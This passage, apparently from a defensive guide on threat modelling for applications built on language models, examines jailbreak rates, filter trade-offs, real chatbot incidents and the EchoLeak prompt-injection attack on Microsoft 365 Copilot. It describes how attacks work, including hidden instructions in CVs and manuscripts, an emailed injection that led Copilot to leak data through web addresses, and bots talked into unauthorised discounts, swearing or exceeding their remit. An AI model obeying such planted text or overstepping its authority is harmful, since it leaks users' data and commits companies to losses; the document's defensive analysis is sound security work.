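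I would not count this loss of capability as a protection in a threat model. The hiring assistant can retrieve the Bristol applicants with one tool call, so it could probably still do so even if a jailbreak made the model less capable. Zhu and colleagues similarly advise AI companies not to rely on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe.

### Repeated attempts

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and about a 95 per cent chance in 300. (The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, for *n* attempts with probability *p* each.) Developers should do this calculation before relying on a product that claims to block 99 per cent of attacks.

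Real attempts are not independent, though. Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request to a model 100 times without changing it, and the success rate was 50 per cent by the stricter judge's count. If every request had the same 0.7 per cent chance on each attempt, half would succeed within 100 attempts and 94 per cent within 400. But the rate would also be 50 per cent if half the requests succeeded easily and the other half never did, and in that case another 300 attempts would add no successes.

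Franco's results look more like the second situation. Successful attacks usually worked within the first one or two rounds of rewriting, and further rounds added little. But the formula also ignores a person's ability to learn from each refusal and switch to a different approach. The 95 per cent figure is best read as a warning about small percentages. A limit on attempts per account is worth having in either situation.

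### How filters work and what they miss

An input or output filter usually uses a smaller model to score how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the application blocks the text or alerts someone. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest users.

In simpler designs, a filter looks for forbidden phrases, or converts a message into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to known attacks. The application can also ask the main model to review its own answer, or generate several answers and choose the safest. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues tested five lightweight defences of this sort on ten small open models in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with a lot of reasoning consistently got through.

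An attacker can exploit predictable blind spots in filters that read text by encoding or translating the harmful part, putting it in an image, or spreading it over several turns, as in Crescendo. Timm and colleagues advise developers to build filters that decode common encodings and read the whole conversation, and to treat them as one layer of defence among several. Whoever runs the model can add two more layers by monitoring its reasoning before it answers and checking its internal activity for signs of a harmful reply. A developer who uses a model through an API mostly has to trust the provider to add these layers.

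Published results for defences deserve some suspicion. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models offered as services and found that researchers test defences on live services less than half as often as they test attacks. A vendor's block rate means little unless the testers knew how the filter worked and tried to get around it.

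False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose an online shop's help desk has 50,000 conversations in a month, and 50 of them are hostile. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.01 × 49,950 ≈ 500
- Share of alarms that are real: 45 ÷ 545 ≈ 8 per cent

So eleven out of twelve alarms are about honest customers, and five hostile conversations still get through. Even a decent filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are this rare, because 1 per cent of the honest conversations is more than 90 per cent of the hostile ones. If the filter blocks automatically, the shop turns away about 500 honest customers a month. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 18 hours a month.

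The shop could raise the threshold. If the filter then wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest conversations but caught only 70 per cent of hostile ones, it would raise 35 real alarms and about 50 false ones. That many alarms would be much easier to handle, but the filter would miss 15 hostile conversations. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what an attacker could do in those conversations. It probably is worthwhile for a chatbot that only answers questions about delivery times.

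### What a threat model may assume

A model's refusals can't be the whole response to a serious threat, whichever model the application uses. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Some refusals are still useful, though. For certain kinds of malicious request, the testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

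Developers can fairly assume that refusals and filters make jailbreaks rarer, slower and more expensive, but the size of the effect is specific to each setup. The threat model should therefore name the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the filters around it and the date of the test behind any estimate. If any of these changes, the old estimate no longer applies. The differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and between Grok with reasoning on and off, justify this rule. Without a relevant test, a developer who hosts an open-weight model should assume that ordinary users can find a working jailbreak online.

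When estimating the damage, the team should assume that the jailbreak works and leaves the model's abilities intact. The hiring company therefore needs the permission check in its database even if it uses the most robust model available.

Developers should also plan for losing access to the model. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US Commerce Department responded by barring foreign nationals from using the model, according to the security company F5 (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone. It later restored Fable 5 with a new filter, which it says blocks that particular exploit more than 99 per cent of the time (CybersecAsia). In the meantime, any application built on Fable 5 needed a substitute, and one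 chosen in a hurry could easily have been one of the models that could be jailbroken for a few hundred dollars.

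## Customer chatbots and automated decisions: when the model's answer is the harm

A team that assumes a jailbreak will work still has to work out what harm the model's output can do. A model without tools can only produce text, so the harm depends on who reads it and what the application's code does with it. A customer chatbot shows its answer to a customer, while a system that screens CVs or approves expenses may act on the answer before anyone reads it.

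### A car for one dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, noticed that the chat window on the website of a car dealer, Chevrolet of Watsonville, ran on ChatGPT. White asked the chatbot for Python code, and it provided some. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White's screenshots went viral and other people visited the site to see what else the bot would do.

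Chris Bakke got a chatbot to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, which normally starts at $58,195 according to VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1*. The bot added that the offer was legally binding, because Bakke had told it to end its replies that way. Business Insider points out that the offer wasn't binding.

Colin Fraser made a quieter deal, which The Decoder, a technology news site, describes. Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the bot what to offer. The price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax fell from $18,633 to $17,300, and the bot offered to close the deal in the chat. This ought to worry a dealer more than the Tahoe. A real salesperson might well take 7 per cent off, so a customer could plausibly claim to have believed the offer. (The luxury weekend at a resort that came with the car would be harder to explain.)

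Fullpath, which supplied the bot, thought it had done well. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, Horwitz (2023) reports that 99 per cent of 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things failed. Horwitz is Fullpath's chief executive, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused. A 99 per cent failure rate still leaves 30 successes, and a single screenshot of a one-dollar car was enough to make the news. According to Horwitz, nobody extracted any confidential data, which is the more important result for the dealer.

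The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* named Chevy in its headline, although General Motors told the publication that the bot was a third-party tool that individual dealers choose.

### Wrong advice with no attacker

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The bot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction, and exchanged emails with the airline for months without getting it.

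In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

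Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The ruling is evidence about who pays when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but it can't be used to estimate how often language models do so.

Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless and that he had reasonably relied on its chatbot's answer. Someone who manipulated a chatbot into offering a car for one dollar could hardly claim reasonable reliance. An honest customer misled by a believable wrong answer may therefore have a better claim than an attacker, and a company that tests its chatbot only against jailbreaks will miss the mistakes most likely to cost it money.

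German courts have since ruled similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case where a cosmetic clinic's chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible and prohibited the claims, though it allowed an appeal. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. In California, a 2025 law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

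DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards something close to strict liability, where a company is liable however careful it was. The Air Canada ruling doesn't go that far, because the airline lost for failing to take reasonable care. A company with records of testing and corrections would at least have had an argument, though the tribunal did not say how much care would have been enough.

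Publicity can cost a company money even when no court is involved. In 2026 BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for a used X3, exactly the amount the customer still owed on it. The dealership explained that the bot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that an employee withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. The customer had not known that Quinn was a chatbot, according to motors.mega.mu's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

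| | Chevrolet of Watsonville | Air Canada | BMW Toronto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Visitors, mostly after a funny screenshot | None | None |
| Main asset | The dealer's reputation | The accuracy of its advice | Control over what it pays for cars |
| Who saw the output | One visitor at a time, then the public | One passenger | One customer, then the press |
| What the company lost | The chatbot, which Fullpath shut down, and some dignity | 812.02 Canadian dollars | The gap between the offer and what it meant to pay |

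### What a jailbreak adds to a chatbot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, couldn't get parcel company DPD's chatbot to find a parcel or transfer the conversation to a person. Beauchamp asked it for a joke, then a poem about how bad the company was, and then asked it to swear. The bot complied each time, even though it had said it wasn't allowed to swear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

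A user got the clothing retailer Gap's chatbot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany, according to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*. Sierra, the startup that supplied the bot, said someone had been trying to jailbreak more than a dozen of its clients' bots. The company said its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap's bot, where the guardrails were misconfigured (EMARKETER, *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*).

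DPD and Sierra both had reason to describe the failure as a slip. But if they were right, neither attacker needed a clever new technique, and running a short set of hostile test questions after each update or installation could have caught the problem.

When a customer gets a chatbot to swear, it hurts only the company, but a chatbot's advice can hurt the customer. A reporter from The Information asked the chatbot of AutoRabit, a firm that helps developers manage code, about magic mushrooms, and it recommended that first-time users take a smaller dose. The reporter did not need a jailbreak to get this answer, just a question the company had not planned for.

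Microsoft wrote in its post of 4 June 2024 that harmful content shown to a single user is a limited incident. The same post lists misbehaving in a "newsworthy and screenshot-able way" among the risks of a jailbreak. The user of a public chatbot decides how many people see the output, so a company can't count on an incident staying small.

A jailbreak can also give people free use of a model that the company pays for. In March 2026 developers noticed that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, would write code. One of them worked out how the chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers, and another connected a programming tool directly to the bot. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Chipotle soon blocked this access, but by then the second developer had published instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots.

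A lawyer interviewed by Gizmodo compared this to taking too many free cheese samples, and a law professor thought it did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. That may be true when a few people type questions into a chat window, but software can send far more questions. If an ordinary conversation costs a company half a cent and a long programming session costs 50 cents, 200 programming sessions a day would cost as much as 20,000 ordinary conversations. A cap on message length and a daily limit per visitor would keep the bill down, and the company would not have to judge what the messages are about.

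A jailbroken chatbot may also reveal its system prompt. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a list of threats for software that uses a language model, treats this as one case of information disclosure. The harm depends on what the developer put in the prompt. If it only tells the bot to be polite and discuss only cars, a leak does almost no harm. If it contains the lowest price the dealer will accept, every customer who extracts it can bargain down to that figure. The developer should write the system prompt as though customers will read it.

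### What helps a chatbot

Narrowing the task works fairly well against off-topic requests. About a day after the Watsonville screenshots appeared, The Autopian tried Fullpath's bots at other dealers and found that they refused questions with no connection to cars or only a vague one. According to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath had also started banning pranksters automatically. Another dealer's bot refused to sell a Blazer for a dollar. Journalists made only a few attempts, so the results show only that the easy tricks had stopped working.

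Limiting the chatbot to a narrow task would not have stopped Fraser, however, because customers on a dealer's website do haggle over the price of a Chevrolet. It would not have helped Moffatt either, who asked an airline about air fares.

Fixed wording suits these cases better. For any answer that commits the company, such as a price, a refund rule or a doctor's qualifications, the company writes the text in advance and the model only chooses which to show. Air Canada had a correct statement of its policy on the linked page. If the application had displayed that passage without letting the bot rephrase it, Moffatt would have known the policy before booking. The model can still choose the wrong text. The application should also show the fixed text alone, because a sentence added by the model could contradict it.

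A disclaimer is a poor substitute. Horwitz mentions Fullpath's "big disclaimers", which might well help a dealer against someone who is obviously joking. But an honest customer has no particular reason to distrust the one sentence that is wrong, and neither the Canadian tribunal nor the court in the Google case accepted that customers should have checked.

Ordinary code can then check whatever the model still writes itself. If a reply contains a price, the code can compare it with the price in the stock list and block the reply if they differ. That would have blocked the replies about the Tahoe and the Trax, however persuasive the visitor was. Code can also search for the exact job titles that the Hamm court barred the clinic from using, which are named in the text of the order published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation. That search would miss a paraphrase, though,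 and no simple check could have determined whether DPD's poem was acceptable.

A person can confirm an offer before it takes effect, provided the customer is told in time that the offer needs confirmation. BMW Toronto had a human check, but it came after Quinn had named a price and booked an appointment to complete the sale. By then, withdrawing the offer looked like breaking a promise.

### When an answer triggers a decision

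A customer of a small British shop reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer a discount and then keep raising it. The bot eventually produced a coupon code for 80 per cent off, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes the story from a social media post, so the details may be wrong. But it illustrates why a chatbot is riskier if the shop's checkout accepts any code the bot makes up, because the bot's text is then as good as money.

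CV screening can work in much the same way. The model reads a CV and writes a score, and ordinary code invites everyone who scores at least 7 out of 10. The model has no tools, but its score determines who is invited. An applicant who hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to give full marks, as in David C's example, can therefore get an invitation.

In an example Shostack invented, an employee claims expenses for a stay at the Ritz and adds a sentimental story about a grandmother who always approved such claims to keep her staff loyal. Shostack expects a 2026 model with no other controls to approve the claim. The same story might only get an amusing reply from a customer chatbot, but from a system that pays claims it gets money by deception, which is fraud in the everyday sense, if not necessarily the legal one. Microsoft's point that a jailbreak gives a model no new abilities offers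 little reassurance here, because the company has already given this model the ability to approve payments.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research manuscripts in which the authors had hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable review, in white or tiny text that a human reader would miss. One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI. But a trap doesn't need to ask for praise, since an instruction to use an odd word, for instance, would be enough to show that an AI wrote the review.

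In each of these systems, the likely attacker is the person the model is judging. Applicants, employees and authors already have to submit text, so they need no special access. The employee is a logged-in user, so the expense story is a jailbreak. The CV and the manuscript reach the model through someone else, so they are indirect prompt injections. That distinction matters less than usual here, because in every case the writer of the text gains directly if the answer changes.

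The attacker's motive also affects whether the company finds out. People who trick a customer chatbot for fun usually post the result. Someone who tricks a screening system into giving them an interview will keep quiet about it, and the applicant who lost the place never learns why. A lack of reported attacks on a screening system is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

Rare attacks matter more when a model ranks applicants. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, four of them hide instructions in their CVs, and the company interviews the five with the highest scores. If the instructions work half the time and earn a top score when they do, two of the five interviews go to cheats. The 2 per cent of applicants who attacked the system then get 40 per cent of the interviews.

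These systems can also cause harm without an attacker, as Air Canada's chatbot did. Shostack warns that a model may have learned to favour men for a job, and that a company that relies on its scores may break the law. The company must also be able to explain why it chose one applicant over another. It can't rely on asking the model afterwards, because the model will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the score.

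### What helps a decision system

Rules in ordinary code work best when the decision depends on facts that code can check. An expense system can compare the hotel bill with the company's limit and look for a matching receipt. A story about a grandmother can't change the result of that comparison. The model can still handle the fiddly part, such as deciding whether "client dinner, 4 people" counts as a meal or as entertainment.

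A limit in code also lets the company calculate its maximum loss without knowing how good the attacks are. Suppose staff file 2,000 claims a month and the system may approve claims of up to £50 by itself. If 5 per cent of the claims are dishonest and all succeed, the company loses at most 100 × £50 = £5,000 a month. The company also needs a monthly limit per employee, or someone will split a £900 bill into 18 claims.

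Hiring is harder because code can check whether an applicant has a required licence, but not whether five years of varied work add up to good experience. If the company asks the model for an overall score, the model may follow a planted instruction to give a high one. The company can at least ask a narrower question, such as how many years the applicant spent in a named kind of job and which lines of the CV support that figure. Code or a recruiter can then compare the answer with the CV. An applicant can still plant a false figure, but that is an ordinary lie on a CV, which the employer can check as it would any other. If the company stores the supporting lines, it can also better explain its choice.

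The application can deal with hidden text separately, by giving the model only what a person would see on the page. Applicants can still try to persuade the model with visible instructions, but a recruiter might read them. Removing hidden text is also more dependable than searching for suspicious phrases, which an attacker can always reword.

For the decision itself, David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applicants can't invite themselves to interview, so a model that has read their CVs shouldn't be able to invite them either. Followed strictly, this would prevent automatic invitations, but the model could still sort the applications and pick out relevant passages for a recruiter, who would choose whom to invite.

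Code can check the least when the decision is about a manuscript. It can check the manuscript's length and whether its references exist, but the decision depends on whether the argument is good, which code can't judge. A journal that lets a model decide therefore has almost no other check on the decision.

### People can be deceived too

Companies often plan to have a person decide contested cases, but nobody contests an approval. If staff review only complaints from rejected applicants, they will spend their time on honest people and never see the applications that were approved because of hidden instructions.

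Staff should therefore also review some approvals, including all the expensive ones and a random sample of the rest. If they check one approval in ten, an employee who cheats once will probably go undetected. An employee who cheats every month for a year has a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^12) of having at least one false claim checked, although the reviewer still has to recognise it as false.

People fall for such stories too. Recruiters believed padded CVs and managers signed dubious expense claims long before language models existed. So a fair test would compare the model with the person it replaces, who may be tired after reviewing hundreds of claims that week.

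A human signature is no guarantee, as the objection says, but a human reviewer and a model are still not equivalent. A person won't obey white text that they can't see, and will probably find it odd if a hotel bill comes with a story about somebody's grandmother. A trick aimed at people also has to work on many different people, whereas if a hundred employers screen CVs with the same model, one successful text may get through at many of them. An attacker can also practise on the model at home first.

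Much of this advantage disappears if the reviewer sees only the model's summary, because a planted instruction that raised the score can also make the summary more favourable. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, that people may also rely heavily on a model's answer even when it is false. To catch the model's mistakes, a recruiter needs the original CV and enough time to read it, preferably before seeing the score.

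## An assistant that reads other people's messages: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A sentence hidden in a CV can raise an applicant's score. If the assistant that reads the CV can also open a company's internal files, a similar sentence might get those files sent to a stranger. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a way to do this to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. The attack, known as EchoLeak, needed only an email from outside the company, and its victim was the person using Copilot.

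Microsoft published its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network" and rates it 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The Skeleton Key attacker, by contrast, already had legitimate access.

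*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material. Reddy and Gujral did not reproduce the attack and had no access to Microsoft's filters, so some of their explanation is inference.

### How the data got out

The attacker in their account cannot log in to Copilot and has no other access to the victim's company, but can send an email to an employee. The employee sometimes asks Copilot to summarise recent messages or find information about a project, and Copilot can read whatever mail and files the employee can read. The data then flows like this:

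1. The outsider's email arrives in the employee's mailbox.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant text, and the outsider's email is among the results.
3. The application puts the email into the same prompt as the internal documents and the employee's question.
4. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes an answer containing a web address that has confidential details built into it.
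5. The employee's software displays the answer and automatically contacts that address, which delivers the details to the attacker.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The attacker can't choose when it happens, because the employee must first ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. This limit offers little protection in an office where people use Copilot every day.

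The data crossed five trust boundaries on the way.

| Boundary | What should have stopped the attack | Why it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The email enters the mailbox | Spam and malware filters | The email was only text, with nothing malicious attached |
| The email enters the prompt | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary business request to a person |
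| The email meets internal documents | No firm separation existed | Copilot used outside and inside text together |
| The answer leaves the model | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter did not recognise every form a link can take |
| The software displays the answer | A list of web addresses it may contact | A Microsoft service on the list could pass the request on |

Microsoft had clearly thought about this kind of attack, since two of these controls existed specifically to stop injected instructions and outgoing links. The list of approved addresses, a standard web security measure, failed. It included an address because Microsoft owned it, but the service there would fetch content from elsewhere on request. Before approving an address, a team needs to know what the service there will do for anyone who sends it a request.

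The third row is the most serious for a threat model. Nothing kept a stranger's email out of a prompt that also held confidential files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the design itself would have stopped EchoLeak if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects.

The employee could not be relied on to catch the attack either, because the email told Copilot not to mention the email, and the answer showed at most what looked like a broken image.

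### What Microsoft fixed

Aim Security reported the problem privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about a month before anyone published the details, so customers had nothing to install. The record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, is tagged as concerning a service that only the vendor hosts. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

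According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts. Those options deal with the third row of the table, but an assistant that ignores outside mail can't summarise a customer's complaint.

Reddy and Gujral also compare eight possible defences against six steps of the attack. They call the comparison theoretical. One passage refers to tests, but they say elsewhere that they did not run them, so the comparison is best treated as informed opinion. Separating outside text from inside text helps against the early steps, and restricting what the software may contact helps against the last ones. Only human review of outside content covers nearly all the steps, but it would make Copilot very tedious to use.

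They describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection that took data out of a production AI system. This is doubtful, because *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published five days after Microsoft's entry, lists more than a dozen similar reports about real products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Google Bard and Slack. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left.

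### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a privileged program that someone tricks into using its access on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the original story, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

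Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler was allowed to write in that directory, so the operating system opened the file for it, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and the operating system, and no way to indicate which it was using. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct when it was first written. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file but did not have one.

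Like the compiler, Copilot had access that the attacker lacked and used it for the attacker's benefit. But Copilot had only the employee's authority, whereas the compiler misused its own. The employee was entitled to read every document that Copilot retrieved, so a database that checked the employee's identity on every search, as the hiring company's should, would have released the same documents.

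Hardy's solution therefore doesn't transfer directly. It would require each request to carry the permissions of whoever caused it, and the sender of the email has none. But once the email and the employee's question are in the same prompt, nothing reliably records which of them caused a particular sentence in the answer. The application has to act earlier, when the email enters the prompt, for example by withdrawing the model's access to sensitive files or the outside world.

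### Why the reassurance about Skeleton Key does not carry over

Microsoft's point that a jailbreak gives a model no new abilities also applies to EchoLeak. Copilot could already read the files and write answers containing web addresses, and EchoLeak used these abilities to leak the data.

The premise that fails in Microsoft's argument is that the attacker already has legitimate access. Suppose the hiring company has fixed its permissions, so the assistant gives a Leeds recruiter only Leeds records. If the recruiter jailbreaks it, the worst result is a list of applicants whom the recruiter could have looked up anyway. If an applicant jailbreaks it through a CV, and the assistant has a way to send data out, the applicant may receive the same list under the same permissions, despite not being entitled to see any of those records.

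Microsoft drew the same distinction in a December 2024 article, six months after the Skeleton Key post and six months before it published EchoLeak. In *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, Ho explains that jailbreaks are better known, but indirect attacks are riskier because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

Microsoft's four layers of defence against jailbreaks also need adjusting:

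- An input filter that checks only the user's messages would find an innocent question about a project. It has to read the retrieved documents too.
- An output filter that looks for violence or hate speech would pass an answer about a project milestone. It has to look for data on its way out.
- Abuse monitoring that watches user accounts would see an employee doing ordinary work. The failed attempts are in the mailbox, and the person who made them has no account to suspend.

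The system message can warn the model about outside text, but the warning is itself only more text in the prompt.

Willison worries that developers who confuse the two attacks will ignore indirect prompt injection because they assume it means tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, which they consider the model company's problem. A threat model should therefore have one entry for a user who manipulates the model and another for an outsider who does so while a user is logged in. Pointing out that the user could see the data anyway is a fair response only to the first entry.

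### Are language models inherently confusable?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further than the comparison with Hardy's compiler and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Tymshare's did, but David C doubts that they can repair this one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and data differently.
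2. A language model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data.
3. Filters, labels around outside text and special training all try to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.
4. These additions can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they can't rule them out.

David C sees a strong possibility that prompt injection can never be fully prevented, though he does not claim to have proved it. He concludes that developers should limit what a confused model can do.

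EchoLeak supports the first premise. The GCVE record classifies it as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in output that another component uses. This fits how the data got out, because links and images have a syntax that ordinary code can find and remove. But the instructions in the email were plain English sentences, with no special elements to neutralise. The half of EchoLeak that let data out was a conventional bug with a conventional fix, which helps explain why vendors usually start by blocking the ways data can leave.

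The second premise is true of how a model works, but too strong if it means that a trained model can't tell sources apart at all. Companies train models to rank instructions by source, an idea that Guo and colleagues credit to Wallace and colleagues (2024). Against human attackers who adapted to its replies, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction 63.8 per cent of the time before extra training of this kind and 88.2 per cent afterwards. Such a large improvement would be unlikely if the model could not distinguish its sources.

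The remaining failures fit the fourth premise. The trained model got the maximum score on a fixed set of injections against agents, but human attackers who could adapt still succeeded about one time in eight. These were separate tests, so the gap is only suggestive. Parameterised queries have no comparable failure rate.

Models also seem to do worse when text returned by a tool conflicts with what the user wants, as in EchoLeak. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6 per cent of the time, but followed the user over text returned by a tool only 69.6 per cent of the time. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict did not always do well on the second, so a model chosen for its resistance to jailbreaks may still be easy to mislead with an email. Across both kinds, the 32 configurations tested scored between 32.9 and 97.8 per cent.

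In the same tests, however, several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than planted instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. Warning the model in the system prompt that tool results are untrusted also helped sometimes, depending on the model and how the injected text reached it. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking of instructions as brittle, because a model can give a lower-ranked request too much weight internally.

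Nobody can yet test whether this will remain true of future models. Ken Archer, a product manager at Microsoft, told Ho in 2024 that the architecture should improve with newer versions. Researchers have tried adding a signal to the model's input that marks each text's role, but the model still has to learn how much weight to give that signal. By April 2026 Google did not regard indirect prompt injection as a problem that a company solves and moves on from, according to *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026).

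David C's argument therefore holds in a slightly weaker form. Models can learn to tell sources apart, but nobody can guarantee that they will every time. This weaker claim is enough for a threat model, because an outsider can send ten emails almost as easily as one.

SQL injection is a discouraging precedent. People first described it in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their software, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to fix it.

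### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an agent is in danger of leaking data if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. A team can look for it in a data-flow diagram before writing any code, and this test does not depend on how well the model resists attacks.

| Property | Copilot before the fix | The hiring assistant |
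| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | The employee's mail and files | The CV database |
| Untrusted content | Mail from outside the company | The same CVs |
| A way out | Web addresses that the software contacted automatically | The email function, and possibly the chat window |

A single source can supply two of the three. An email account contains private messages, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. The hiring company has the same problem with CVs, which are both confidential and written by strangers.

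Removing any one property prevents this kind of theft. An office assistant without access to mail or files would be of little use, so the ability to send data out is normally the easiest to remove. But the routes out may be hard to find. Data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, an image that loads automatically, or a link that a user might click. If the hiring company removed the email function, it would still have to check whether its chat window loads images from addresses that the model writes.

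A vendor can review a fixed product and close each route, but users who connect their own tools get no such review. Willison is particularly concerned about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. Two tools that are safe separately can form the trifecta together, and the person who combined them may be the only one who knows they are being used together.

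Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because in web security 95 per cent is a failing grade. This is a fair objection to relying on a filter alone, but a filter that stops most crude attempts is still useful because it leaves fewer for the other controls to handle.

An agent that passes the test can still be unsafe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who called the trifecta and Meta's related Rule of Two helpful rules of thumb. The Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of the properties unless a person approves its actions. Fogel warned that researchers had already made attacks work with only two properties present.

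The trifecta describes the theft of data, but an attacker may want something else. An applicant who plants an instruction in a CV to raise a score does not need the system to send data out. An agent that reads web pages and can make payments might lose its user's money without reading a private document.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) examines whether anyone is attempting such attacks in earnest. It reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses for text intended to instruct an AI system, supplemented by results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. The study confirmed 15,387 instances. In the main search, about 8 pages per million contained one.

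| Apparent purpose | Instances (some count more than once) |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

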